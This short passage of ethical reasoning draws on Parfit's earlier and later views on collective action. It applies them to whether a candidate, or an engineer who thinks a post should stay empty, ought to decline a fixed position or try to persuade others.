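When the number of posts is fixed, Parfit's later view seems the better guide for a single candidate, because no one can refuse on behalf of the other four. But it is still useful to ask, as his earlier work advises, whether one belongs to a group that could do better together and whether one could persuade it to. An engineer who thinks a post should stay empty may achieve very little by quietly declining it, and much more by explaining the decision to others who might take it.
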